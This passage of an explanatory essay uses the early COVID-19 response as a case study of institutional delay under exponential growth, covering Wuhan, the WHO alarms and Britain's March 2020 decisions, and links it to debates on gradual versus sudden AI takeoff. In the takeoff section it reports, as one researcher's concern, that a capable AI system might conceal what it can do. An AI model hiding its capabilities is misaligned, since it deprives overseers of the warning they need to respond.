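# The early COVID-19 response as a test of how institutions react to a visible exponential threat

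## Exponential growth, warning time and the question about AI

Doctors in Wuhan, China, identified the first cases of COVID-19 in December 2019, and by the end of March 2020 nearly 200 countries and territories had reported infections. During those three months governments and health agencies could watch the epidemic grow. A few acted within days of the first reports, but most took forceful measures only weeks after the evidence justified them.

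Some people who study the risks of artificial intelligence expect AI to become dangerous slowly enough for society to see the danger coming and respond. Early 2020 interests them because it is a recent, well-documented case of society seeing a danger coming. Researchers disagree about how much we can learn about AI from this case, and part of the disagreement depends on dates and simple arithmetic.

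### Doubling time, the reproduction number and reporting lag

An epidemic grows exponentially when the number of infections multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time. The doubling time is how long that number takes to double. An epidemic that starts with N infections and keeps doubling every T days reaches N × 2^(t/T) infections after t days.

*Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) fitted growth curves to confirmed cases across Europe and found that they doubled every three days on average before strong measures, with countries ranging from 2.2 to 4.3 days. Most of the early literature, much of it based on Wuhan, had given doubling times of five to seven days. Italian hospital and intensive care admissions, which depend much less on testing, also doubled every two to three days, so more testing does not explain the faster growth. A low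 detection rate does not distort the estimate either, provided the rate stays constant. If a country always finds one infection in ten, its confirmed cases double as fast as its infections.

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one infected person infects. The epidemic grows while R is above 1 and shrinks once it falls below 1. Stopping the growth requires preventing half of transmission if R is 2, and three quarters if R is 4. R doesn't measure how fast the epidemic grows. Pellis and colleagues could derive values of R from 2 to 5 from a single growth rate, depending mostly on how much they assumed people infect others before feeling ill. The doubling time is more useful to a government deciding when to act, and anyone can estimate it from a series of case counts.

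Those counts, however, reflect infections that happened days earlier. Symptoms take about five days to develop, and where health services tested mainly hospital patients, another four or five days passed before a case was recorded. Pellis and colleagues put this reporting lag, the time between an infection and its appearance in the figures, at nine days or more almost everywhere they looked. With cases doubling every three days, confirmed cases can grow eightfold between the start of a measure and the first sign of whether it works. Britain told people with symptoms to isolate themselves from 13 March 2020, and confirmed cases kept rising at the old pace for about nine days. Italy saw much the same after it closed its schools on 5 March.

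At this rate of growth, a government that escalates cautiously, trying a mild measure and waiting for the data before trying a stronger one, may face eight times as many cases at each review as at the last. Doubling a country's hospital capacity would delay the point at which its hospitals fill by only three days.

The gap between known and actual cases can become very large, as it did in Wuhan. Pueyo (2020), in *Coronavirus*, an article of 10 March that drew millions of readers, compared the daily number of diagnoses with the dates on which patients later said their symptoms had begun. On 21 January the authorities learned of about 100 new cases, while some 1,500 people fell ill. By the next day the official total was 444 and the reconstructed total was around 12,000. Even the larger figure is a minimum, since it includes only people whom doctors eventually diagnosed. The delay in diagnosis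 can also hide a decline. New illness in Hubei, the province around Wuhan, peaked within days of the city's closure, yet official counts kept climbing for twelve more days.

### What one death implies

If infections double every three days, a government that waits one week faces about five times as many infections (2^(7/3) ≈ 5), and one that waits two weeks faces about 25 times as many. If they double every six days, a week's delay multiplies infections by only a little more than two.

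Suppose a country reports its first death from the disease. Assume that 1% of infections are fatal and that death comes three weeks after infection.

1. One death in every 100 infections means that about 100 people had caught the virus three weeks ago.
2. Three weeks hold seven doublings, and 2^7 is 128.
3. If nothing slowed the spread, about 12,800 people have caught it by today.

At the same fatality rate, about 128 of those people will die, and no restriction on movement that begins today can prevent their infections.

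The inputs are reasonable round numbers. *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019* (Verity, Okell and colleagues, 2020) puts the mean time from symptoms to death at 17.8 days, based on 24 early deaths in China. *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* cites a median of 5.2 days from infection to symptoms. Together these make 23 days, slightly more than three weeks, which would raise the answer to about 20,000. The first paper also estimated that 0.66% of infections in China were fatal, with a plausible range from 0.39% to 1.33%. A later global analysis, *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022), cites an estimate of 1.15% for a population with the age structure of a typical rich country. An error in the fatality rate has a limited effect, because halving the rate doubles the answer, and at this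 pace the epidemic doubles in three days anyway.

The estimate depends heavily on the doubling time. In March 2020, Pueyo made the same calculation with a doubling time of 6.2 days and a lag of 17.3 days, roughly in line with the literature published by then, and got 800 infections for each death. That is a sixteenth of 12,800, and most of the difference comes from the slower growth. Even so, 800 was startling next to the official figures. At one point Washington State knew of only three cases, and one of those patients had died.

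Washington also shows why the method's estimates shouldn't be taken too literally. By 10 March the state had 22 deaths, which on Pueyo's assumptions meant about 16,000 infections. But 19 of the deaths came from one cluster. When he counted the cluster as a single death, the estimate fell to about 3,000, and a separate estimate by the biologist Trevor Bedford, based on the virus's mutations, gave about 1,100. Deaths can mislead in this way partly because the fatality rate varies with age. The global analysis put it at about 0.06% for people aged 30 and about 20% for people aged 90, so a death at 90 implies around five infections among people of that age, not the hundred implied by the round figure of 1%. One death gives an order of magnitude at best, but that was enough to show that a country with a handful of known cases probably had hundreds or thousands.

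This is school mathematics, but people are bad at it. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, ran three online studies with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In one, participants guessed the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the early days and too low for the latest ones, close to a straight line, and underestimated the growth by 46% on average. In another, everyone was told the current number of infections and that it doubled every three days. Participants who then worked forward in three-day steps predicted far more cases after two weeks than those who guessed in one go, and they supported distancing measures somewhat more. The effect on support was statistically detectable but modest, and the participants were members of the public,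 not ministers with modellers to advise them. In the experiment behind *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, most people expected others to underestimate the growth but still underestimated it themselves, though they did better with doubling times than with daily growth rates.

### Six dates

Public records establish the main events of the first three months. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*, a chronology for members of the US Congress, covers the events in Wuhan. WHO (2020), the World Health Organization's timeline of its own response, covers the international alarms. The period ends on the evening when Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, announced a lockdown, a legal order that most people stay at home except for listed purposes. The official text of his announcement is *Prime Ministers statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)*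 (2020).

| Date | Event | Days since first report | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Wuhan's health commission publicly reports a cluster of 27 pneumonia cases | 0 | Congressional Research Service |
| 20 January 2020 | China confirms that the virus passes from person to person | 20 | Congressional Research Service |
| 23 January 2020 | Wuhan stops public transport and bars residents from leaving | 23 | Congressional Research Service |
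| 30 January 2020 | The WHO declares an international emergency, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China | 30 | WHO |
| 11 March 2020 | The WHO describes the outbreak as a pandemic | 71 | WHO |
| 23 March 2020 | Johnson orders people in Britain to stay at home | 83 | *Prime Ministers statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)* |

The longest gap, 41 days, was between the WHO's emergency declaration and its use of the word "pandemic". By then the agency was concerned about "alarming levels of inaction" as well as the spread of the disease. The next twelve days were long enough for four doublings at the European rate, a sixteenfold increase if nothing slowed the growth.

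### Why the speed of AI progress matters

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The worry is that a system far more capable than people could do irreversible harm if it pursued something else. How well society could prevent this depends partly on how suddenly such systems arrive.

A gradual takeoff, often called a slow takeoff, is a path to very powerful AI that passes through years of visibly stronger systems. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, defined it as world output doubling over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of roughly 3% a year, and a four-year doubling means about 19%. Even a "slow" takeoff therefore involves an economy growing more than six times as fast as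 today's, with faster growth to follow. Christiano thought this the likelier path but left about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff.

The gradual path seems preferable mainly because it gives people more time to respond. If AI transforms the economy before it can threaten anyone's survival, people will notice. Researchers can test how systems somewhat weaker than humans behave, and governments can get involved. In a fast takeoff, safety methods have to work the first time. Krakovna, in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, names three advantages of the slower path: institutions can learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in good time that there is a serious problem. Institutions still have to use these advantages, and Krakovna thought that most had wasted the same three in the pandemic.

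A gradual path also has disadvantages. Many companies and governments would be competing throughout, with nobody able to steer the outcome, whereas a sudden breakthrough might leave one careful developer in charge. *how do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that slow takeoff is probably safer overall, though not unambiguously.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects a fast takeoff, doubts that the warning would be visible. Progress might follow a smooth curve on some measure that people identify only afterwards, while the measures they watch barely move. Regulators could keep useful systems off the market for years, which would hide the economic signs, and a capable system might conceal what it can do. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the point with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its climb from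 5 to 15 in one year results in a paper in a minor journal, while its climb from 66 to 200 in a later year transforms society. If Yudkowsky is right, the pandemic is an optimistic comparison, because everyone could see the counts rise in 2020, even though they were late and incomplete.

### Four questions for each case

A late response can have quite different causes, and they matter differently for AI. An agency that had no means of detecting the virus needed better instruments. A government that had the figures and hesitated had some other problem, and better instruments might not have helped it. Four questions separate the possibilities:

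- When was the signal available?
- What could the institution have done at that point?
- When did it do it?
- Who bore the cost of acting?

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the head of the WHO convened in 2020, used a similar method. It set out when evidence emerged and when local, national and international bodies responded, then compared their actions with their duties under the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs such alarms.

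Hindsight is the main risk in deciding when the warning became visible. Nobody in January 2020 had Pueyo's reconstructed curve for Wuhan, so it cannot count as a warning that officials ignored. The official counts can, and so can any estimate that a competent adviser could have made from them at the time. Officials' options should also be judged by what was possible then, since a health ministry without working tests could not have traced contacts the way one with tests could.

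Institutional delay is the time between a signal that justified action and action strong enough to change the course of events. Announcements and advisory committees do not end this delay. If infections double every three days, a nine-day delay means eight times as many infections, so a difference of a week between two countries deserves attention.

The downside of acting early is the hardest of the four to document. Closing a city or cancelling a season immediately hurts identifiable people, while the people it saves never find out that it saved them. If the measure works, it can look unnecessary. Pueyo's article, addressed to politicians and business leaders, lists the fears he thought were holding them back, including "What if I overreact?" and "Will people laugh at me?" An official with those fears may understand the arithmetic and still wait for someone else to act first.

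## How China and the WHO raised the alarm

The first people to notice the disease moved quickly. Detection took about a week, and most of the delay came later. On 24 December 2019 doctors in Wuhan sent a private laboratory a sample from a pneumonia patient who was not responding to treatment, and sequencing soon pointed to a new coronavirus resembling SARS, which had killed 774 people in 2003. On 30 December the city's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about such cases, and a Chinese business publication reported on one of them the next morning. By the end of that day the WHO had learned of the outbreak by three separate routes, including an email from Taiwan's disease control agency. This chronology comes from *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021), the main report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response.

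### What Chinese officials knew and what they told the public

Also on 30 December, Li Wenliang, a Wuhan doctor, warned former classmates and colleagues on the messaging service WeChat about a SARS-like illness linked to a seafood market. Police summoned him and had him sign a letter, dated 3 January, acknowledging that sharing this information was "illegal". He caught the virus and died on 7 February, prompting great public anger. According to China Media Project's *Reclaiming Doctor Li* (2020), China's anti-corruption agency investigated and, on 19 March, called the reprimand improper. The agency also accused "hostile forces" of turning a loyal Party member into an anti-government hero. Wuhan's police apologised and withdrew the letter within hours, according to Sixth Tone's *Wuhan Police Apologize for Punishing Coronavirus Whistleblower* (2020).

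The cluster was public knowledge by 31 December, so the reprimand did not keep the outbreak secret, but it may have discouraged the reporting of later cases. On 2 January national television broadcast the punishment of eight doctors for "rumor-mongering". Dali Yang, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, told the Associated Press for *China didn't warn public of likely pandemic for 6 key days* (2020) that the broadcast had intimidated the whole medical profession. From 5 to 17 January China's national disease control centre registered no cases from local officials, although hundreds of patients were turning up in hospitals in Wuhan and across the country. The reporters could not establish whether local officials had failed to report the cases or national officials had failed to record them. The public total stood at 41 in mid-January, so to anyone abroad who relied on the official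 figures, the outbreak would have appeared to have stopped.

On 13 January Thailand reported the first confirmed case outside China, which changed minds in Beijing. The next day Ma Xiaowei, the head of the National Health Commission, held a confidential teleconference with provincial health officials. A memo of the meeting, obtained by the Associated Press, quotes him calling the epidemic the most severe challenge since SARS. According to the memo, clusters of cases suggested that the virus could pass between people, and all localities had to "prepare for and respond to a pandemic".

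On 15 January the disease control centre moved to its highest level of emergency response without announcing it. Provinces received 63 pages of instructions, marked "not to be publicly disclosed", on finding suspected cases, opening fever clinics and protecting staff. That day Li Qun, newly in charge of the centre's emergency plans, told state television that the risk of sustained spread between people was low. Over the following days Wuhan held a banquet for tens of thousands of people, and millions began travelling through the city for the Lunar New Year. President Xi Jinping did not speak publicly about the virus until 20 January, when the epidemiologist Zhong Nanshan also confirmed on television that it passed from person to person. By later estimates, more than 3,000 people had caught it in the days before these statements. The authorities closed Wuhan on 23 January, after recording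 830 cases and 25 deaths.

China's government calls its handling open and timely, and some outside experts partly agree. Ray Yip, who used to run the US disease control agency's office in China, told the Associated Press that officials were taking the right steps even if they weren't saying the right things, and that 20 January was not unreasonably late. Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist at the University of Hong Kong, pointed out that health officials who sound a false alarm lose credibility they will need later. Yip's defence works better for hospitals than for the public, because a hospital can open a fever clinic on confidential orders, but people can't keep their distance from one another in response to a danger they don't know about. The documents don't show why officials waited six days to warn the public. Daniel Mattingly, who studies Chinese politics at Yale, guessed that leaders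 wanted stability ahead of the two big political meetings due in March and preferred to see how things developed.

### What a week was worth

China closed Wuhan nine days after Ma's teleconference. In a 2020 *Nature* paper, Shengjie Lai and colleagues used a model to estimate what would have happened in China if measures had come earlier, later or not at all.

They simulated the epidemic within and between 340 Chinese cities, moving people through four states: susceptible, exposed, infectious and removed. They used mobile phone location data to measure how far travel and daily contact had fallen. They inferred how much sooner doctors were isolating cases from the shrinking gap between patients' first symptoms and confirmed diagnoses. They could then vary whether and when three groups of measures took effect: bans on travel between cities, early detection and isolation of cases, and restrictions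 on contact.

The model estimated a total of 114,325 cases by the end of February. The percentage reductions below come from an early version of the paper, as summarised by Medical Xpress (2020). The dates are counted back from the closure of Wuhan, and the last column is calculated from these figures.

| Start of measures | Approximate date | Reduction in cases | Cases by end of February |
|---|---|---|---|
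| As happened | 23 January | none | 114,325 |
| One week earlier | 16 January | 66% | about 39,000 |
| Two weeks earlier | 9 January | 86% | about 16,000 |
| Three weeks earlier | 2 January | 95% | about 5,700 |

The 95% figure is the most striking but the least fair to use against the Chinese government, because on 2 January officials knew of a few dozen pneumonia cases, and Chinese scientists did not have a test for the virus until about 10 January. Only the one-week row matches what Beijing knew, because 16 January falls two days after the memo. Even that row assumes the state could have put everything in place within two days.

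The reductions are about what one would expect if infections were doubling every four and a half to five days, so the result depends more on exponential growth than on the details of the model. Another week's delay would have tripled new infections, and with no measures at all the total would have been 67 times larger. Early detection and isolation reduced cases the most, followed closely by restrictions on contact. Travel bans between cities had the least effect because the virus had already left Hubei.

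The Johns Hopkins Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium's review of the study lists several weaknesses. China introduced its measures almost simultaneously, so each of the three groups combines many policies. The model assumes that a detected patient infects nobody else, which may overstate the benefit of detection. The model also implies that China found more than half of its cases, so the real epidemic may have been considerably larger. These weaknesses cast more doubt on the totals and the ranking of the measures than on the value of starting earlier.

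*Effects of Proactive Social Distancing on COVID-19 Outbreaks in 58 Cities, China* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2020) estimated that each day's delay in starting social distancing put off containment by about 2.4 days, with a plausible range of 1 to almost 4. At the central estimate, a city that waited a week needed about 17 more days to contain its outbreak. Waiting therefore also prolonged the disruption that officials may have hoped to avoid.

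### Why the WHO's emergency committee split

The WHO passed on news of the outbreak quickly once it heard. It asked China for more information on 1 January and alerted all governments on 5 January. It mentioned that the virus might spread between people, but would not tell governments to assume so before there was proof. The Independent Panel thought it should have, because new respiratory viruses usually spread that way and the assumption would have been safer.

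In 2020 the highest alert under the International Health Regulations was the declaration of a "public health emergency of international concern", an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. Before declaring one, the WHO's director-general must convene an emergency committee of experts from a standing roster. The affected country may present its views and the committee gives advice, but the director-general makes the final decision.

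The committee met by teleconference on 22 and 23 January. China reported 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths, and said that chains of infection in Wuhan had reached a fourth generation. Members also saw a preliminary estimate of the reproduction number, between 1.4 and 2.5, which pointed to a growing epidemic. Down To Earth (2020) reported that, according to the chairman, Didier Houssin, about half the members wanted to declare an emergency because cases were rising. Others thought it was too early. The WHO's statement on the meeting gives their reason as the "restrictive and binary nature" of the declaration. The only choices were to declare an emergency or not, so members who thought the outbreak serious but uncertain could not recommend a lesser alert. The committee advised against a declaration and asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert.

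The Independent Panel later concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January, though it acknowledged that it was judging with hindsight. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, travelled to Beijing to meet Xi, and the committee met again on 30 January. In the week since it last met, China's confirmed cases had risen nearly fourteenfold, from 557 to 7,711, though some of the increase probably came from doctors confirming earlier infections. This time the committee recommended a declaration, and Tedros made one that day.

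### What the declaration required

The declaration gave governments few new duties. The WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020) reminded them that they had to share information with the WHO, but the WHO had told them the same thing a week earlier, when it had made no declaration. A country that turned away international travellers or goods, or delayed them for more than 24 hours, had to send the WHO its public health reasons within 48 hours. The committee advised against any restriction on travel or trade.

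It also said that countries could still interrupt the spread if they found cases early, isolated and treated them, traced their contacts and promoted social distancing. This was the important part of the message, but the regulations define such recommendations as non-binding advice. Governments had to explain border closures but did not have to explain a failure to test or trace. The drafters had reasons for requiring governments to justify closures, since a country that expects to lose its trade and tourism may prefer to conceal an outbreak.

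### The month after the alarm

On 4 February Tedros told member states that there were 176 cases in 24 countries outside China. By 11 March there were 118,000 cases worldwide, in 114 countries. Most governments did little in between. The Independent Panel called February 2020 "a lost month" and found that a strikingly large number of countries took concerted action only in March, when cases were widespread at home or hospitals were beginning to fill.

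The low case counts outside China were less reassuring than they looked. Most of the known patients had travelled in China, but many countries at first tested only people who had symptoms and had recently been to Wuhan, so they were unlikely to detect cases in anyone else.

The Panel gave two explanations for the inaction. Governments did not sufficiently appreciate the threat or know how to respond to it, and "wait and see" seemed less burdensome than acting while they were unsure how bad it would be. Waiting can be a reasonable response to uncertainty when a danger grows slowly, but COVID-19 cases could double several times in a month, even at the slower rates reported in early studies.

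The Panel reviewed 28 countries and found that those that recognised the threat early and reacted comprehensively fared much better than those that waited. It had chosen the countries partly because their death rates were very low, middling or very high, which made it easy to find contrasts but harder to tell what caused them. More surprisingly, international rankings of countries' readiness for an epidemic did not predict how well they did. The United States had come first in one of the best-known rankings. The Panel thought the rankings had left out political leadership, public trust and the ability to adapt quickly.

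### Why the word "pandemic" had more effect

The regulations of the time did not contain the word "pandemic", and the WHO had used it mainly for influenza. Charles Clift of the London think tank Chatham House explains in *Coronavirus: Public Health Emergency or Pandemic – Does Timing Matter?* (2020) that the WHO held the word back because it feared governments would give up on containment. In influenza planning, a pandemic traditionally meant that countries should stop trying to contain the disease and try to reduce its effects instead. When Tedros used the word on 11 March, he added that it did not change the WHO's assessment of the threat.

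Governments reacted anyway. The United States declared a national emergency two days later, and within a week at least 16 countries had announced what Clift calls lockdowns "of varying rigour". Part of the reason must be that everyone has some idea of what a pandemic is, whereas international emergencies were less familiar because the WHO had declared only six in its history. The first, over swine flu in 2009, had brought accusations of overreaction, and Clift suggests that this criticism may have made the agency slower to declare an emergency over Ebola in 2014.

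The effect of the word "pandemic" is impossible to measure because Italy had already locked down the whole country on 9 March, and by then other European governments could see the epidemic in their own hospitals. Clift finds it hard to believe that the announcement had no influence, but many of the 16 would probably have acted that month anyway.

Tedros answered critics in April 2020 by saying that he had declared the emergency at the right time, when there were fewer than 100 cases and no deaths outside China, and that the world should have listened. A year after the pandemic announcement, he still insisted that the WHO had sounded its highest alarm on 30 January, the news agency AFP reported in *Year on, WHO says COVID early alarm fell on some deaf ears* (2021). His emergencies director, Michael Ryan, said that perhaps the WHO needed to shout louder, "but maybe some people need hearing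 aids." He conceded that the public might not have understood the declaration, but thought governments had no such excuse, because all 194 member states had agreed that it would trigger collective action.

They are right about the dates, and the defence is strong for February. It is weaker for January, when the WHO declined to recommend precaution and its committee let a week pass. It also does not explain why the WHO kept relying on a formal alarm that most governments were visibly ignoring.

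### The alarm levels since 2025

Member states agreed amendments to the regulations in June 2024, and these came into force on 19 September 2025. They add a "pandemic emergency" above the existing international emergency. The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) sets four conditions for declaring one. A communicable disease must require rapid, coordinated international action, and it must be, or be at high risk of, spreading widely across several countries, overwhelming their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption. As before, the director-general decides after consulting an emergency committee.

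High risk is enough to trigger the new alarm, so a director-general could use it before hospitals fill. It also gives legal standing to "pandemic", the word that governments seemed to notice in 2020. But the committee that split in January 2020 had wanted a level below the existing alarm, for a worrying but still uncertain outbreak. Negotiators considered an "early action alert" roughly like this and rejected it. Eleven states, including the United States, Germany and Brazil, have rejected the amendments, seven of them because they first need approval from their parliaments. For the countries that accepted the amendments, the recommendations that follow either alarm are still non-binding.

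## Britain from February to the lockdown of 23 March

Britain, like most other countries, did little to prepare for the virus in February 2020. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which has the power to demand documents and question witnesses, has since examined how this happened. It published its 800-page *Module 2 Report*, on political decision-making, in November 2025. The inquiry's chair, the retired judge Heather Hallett, summed up the response of the country's four governments (the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland) as "too little, too late".

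She thought the decisions were hard, because ministers often had no good option and at first lacked data. She found that by late March they genuinely and reasonably believed a lockdown was necessary, but she criticised them because their own earlier inaction had left them no alternative.

### February

Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) first discussed the virus early, on 22 January, the day the WHO's emergency committee first met. According to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), SAGE gives ministers a consensus view of the science and does not make policy. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, co-chaired it.

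British emergency planners prepare for a "reasonable worst case", the most severe version of an event that they consider plausible. For COVID-19, the reasonable worst case was that up to 80% of the population would catch the virus. Hallett found that all four governments knew this. In a population of about 67 million, 80% would be nearly 54 million infections and, if 1% were fatal, about 540,000 deaths.

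In late February the head of the government's civil emergencies unit sent Johnson a paper describing the worst case in some detail and saying that a global pandemic looked increasingly likely. When the inquiry later asked Mark Sedwill, who had been Britain's most senior civil servant, about this paper, he said the advice at the time was that nobody could stop the virus and that its spread "could only be managed", the BBC reported. On that view, government measures could flatten the curve, but most of the infections would still happen. This may explain some of the calm in February, since a government has less reason to hurry if it expects a large epidemic whatever it does.

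Britain handles national emergencies through a committee called COBR, or Cobra, which the prime minister can chair or leave to another minister. Johnson chaired none of its meetings in February, and the full Cabinet did not meet during the school half-term holiday, according to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*. COBR still met under the health secretary, but only a prime minister could easily make every department treat the virus as its main task, and Hallett thought the crisis needed leadership "from the very top".

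The governments could have done much more in February without requiring anyone to stay at home or close a business. They could have planned for a lockdown, including how to end one and how to protect children and vulnerable people from its effects. They could also have expanded testing and contact tracing, which they were learning were inadequate for a pandemic. If the virus had faded away, they would have lost only some money and officials' time. Hallett found that the governments did no planning for a lockdown before imposing one. They had relied partly on misleading assurances that the country was well prepared.

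### From 12 March to 23 March

England recorded its first death on 5 March. Within days the UK had 273 confirmed cases and two deaths, according to the inquiry's report, as quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2025).

Until then Britain had been trying to contain the virus by finding cases and tracing their contacts. The inquiry found that containment had failed by 12 March, but that SAGE's experts did not advise a change because they did not know how widely the virus was spreading. Whitty also held back because he "did not wish the UK to be the first country to abandon containment", in the report's words, as quoted by the BBC. He preferred to wait for the WHO to move, which the inquiry thought was wrong.

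On 12 March the government asked people with a fever or a new cough to isolate themselves. The next day SAGE discussed extending isolation to their whole households for 14 days. *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020) notes that confining a household makes its members more likely to infect one another. SAGE asked its modellers to agree on the size of this risk by its next meeting, expected on 17 March. The government announced household isolation on 16 March, a day before that meeting was due.

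On 16 March the government asked everyone to avoid unnecessary contact and travel, to work from home if they could, and to stay away from pubs and theatres. This was only advice, and pubs remained open. By 18 March SAGE was considering a paper on tighter restrictions in London, up to a lockdown of the city. On 20 March the government ordered pubs, restaurants and gyms across the country to close, and schools shut to most pupils at the end of the day.

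When Johnson announced the national lockdown on 23 March, almost 300 people had died, more than 100 of them in the previous two days. Deaths had risen about 150-fold in roughly two weeks. SAGE estimated that cases were doubling every three to four days and that London's intensive care units would be full within ten days.

### Six days or three

In July 2020, Vallance told a House of Commons committee why SAGE's advice had changed in March. He said its modellers had believed the epidemic was doubling every six or seven days, and then saw that it was doubling every three. They realised that Britain was further into its epidemic than they had thought, and SAGE advised the government to introduce its remaining measures as soon as possible.

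The table compares some consequences of the two doubling times. Its third row uses the same assumptions as the earlier calculation from one death.

| | Doubling every six days | Doubling every three days |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in one week | 2.2-fold | 5-fold |
| Growth during a nine-day reporting lag | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| Total infections implied by two deaths | about 2,300 | about 25,600 |
| Time for intensive care units to go from a tenth full to full | 20 days | 10 days |

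Planners who overestimate the doubling time therefore expect each future stage of the epidemic to arrive later than it will. They also underestimate how many people already have the virus, because they allow for too little growth since the people who died most recently were infected. The two figures in the third row are not very reliable, since they are based on only two deaths, but the elevenfold difference between them comes entirely from the doubling time.

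SAGE's assumed doubling time of six or seven days matched most of the early literature. Britain's own counts were small in early March, and a rise could have reflected more testing or more returning travellers. Italy's counts were larger, and Pellis and colleagues later showed that Italian hospital admissions had been doubling at least twice as fast as SAGE assumed. Vallance told the committee that SAGE changed its advice because of the doubling time, not because of any explicit estimate of how many weeks Britain was behind Italy. Hallett's report concludes that events in Italy should have prompted urgent planning in all four nations.

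Accounts differ on when SAGE noticed the error. Vallance dated the discovery to the middle of March, which would make it a reason for the measures of 16 March. At least one critic dates it to SAGE's meeting on 23 March. If the critic is right, the government chose its advisory measures while its scientists still thought they had twice as much time as they did.

### The fear that people would tire

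Some people in government also believed that the public would not put up with strict measures for long, an idea known as "behavioural fatigue". On this view, if restrictions began too early, people would stop following them as the epidemic peaked, so the government should save the strictest measures until the peak was near.

The argument about fatigue made the error about doubling time more harmful, though each might have done limited damage alone. A modeller who thinks infections are doubling every six days will put the peak much further off than it is, and a minister who fears fatigue will then conclude that it is too early for strict measures.

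Behavioural fatigue had little scientific support. Robert West, a psychologist on SPI-B, the SAGE subgroup that advised on behavioural science, said that the concept did not exist in the field (Vincent Wood, 2020, *Government delayed lockdown over fears of 'behavioural fatigue'*). The inquiry could not hold any one body responsible for the idea. Hallett notes that the Cabinet Office and Downing Street had their own behavioural teams, and gives fatigue as an example of advice for which nobody was clearly accountable.

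The lockdown tested the prediction of fatigue. The government began to relax it after seven weeks. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) estimated that R was 0.68 on 16 April, more than three weeks in, and did not rise above 1 in every region until mid-August, after months of easing. During England's second lockdown, in November, R was higher, at 0.88. The second lockdown was also looser, with schools and some workplaces open, so the higher R was not necessarily due to fatigue.

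The test isn't perfect, because people who stayed at home in April had seen hospitals fill and hundreds die. They might have been less willing to do so on 9 March, when only a handful had died. But the fatigue argument was about how long people would keep complying, not whether they would start.

### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

Hallett's most widely reported finding was that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave (up to 1 July 2020) by 48%, or about 23,000. The estimate comes from a model by Knock and colleagues, a team based mainly at Imperial College London, and from evidence one of them, Neil Ferguson, gave to the inquiry.

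The model divides people by age and moves them from susceptible to infected to recovered or dead. It models care homes and each stage of hospital care separately. The team fitted it to seven regions of England using deaths, hospital admissions, bed occupancy, virus tests and antibody surveys. Using several kinds of data helps because each has different flaws; antibody surveys, for example, pick up infections in people who were never tested. The fitted model estimated R at 2.8 before any measures and the fatality rate at 1.0% of infections.

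The researchers then reran the epidemic with different dates for the lockdown:

| Start of lockdown | Deaths in England by 1 July | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| 23 March, as happened | 48,600 | not applicable |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

These central figures give a 47% reduction in deaths. Compared with the 48,600 deaths, the range for the earlier lockdown is about 10,000 to 33,000 lives saved.

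The range covers only the uncertainty inside the model. The model assumes that infections do not travel between regions, and it does not represent individual households or care homes. Its transmission rate can change course only on the dates of major policy changes, which limits how well it can separate the effect of an order from changes people were making anyway. The scenario also assumes that the public would have responded to an earlier lockdown much as it did to the real one. It ends in July, before the second wave. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have made that wave larger, because fewer people would have been immune, unless the government had also brought its autumn measures forward.

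In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation criticised how the inquiry had presented the figure. The report's summary said that modelling had "established" the reduction, which the regulator thought overstated its certainty. When the regulator asked Ferguson what the scenario had assumed, he confirmed that both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March started a week earlier in it. The summary had described a lockdown on or soon after 16 March and mentioned no change to the voluntary measures.

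In the scenario Ferguson described, the government asks people to avoid contact on 9 March and orders them to stay at home on the 16th. In the one the summary described, people carry on much as they did until the lockdown begins on the 16th. The second would presumably have saved fewer lives, but the 23,000 estimate can't show how many fewer.

Ben Connah, the inquiry's secretary, conceded in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definite. He pointed out that the main report says an earlier lockdown "could have" saved 23,000 lives, and that the published paper had not made clear how it treated the voluntary measures. He also said that Hallett's conclusion about timing relied on all the evidence before her, not on a single model. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson went further than the regulator and accused the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled history,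 according to Johnston (2026) in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*.

The criticisms of the wording are fair, but the estimate does not look inflated. If infections double every three days and a government brings all its measures forward by a week, the epidemic should end up about 80% smaller. Knock and colleagues may have found a smaller effect partly because transmission inside care homes continued during the lockdown. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, a separate study, estimated that starting both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier would have reduced confirmed cases in England by 74% and deaths by about 34,000 by 1 June. It also found that the full lockdown could have lasted 35 days instead of 69, so the delay probably prolonged the restrictions as well as increasing the death toll.

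### Whether infections were already falling

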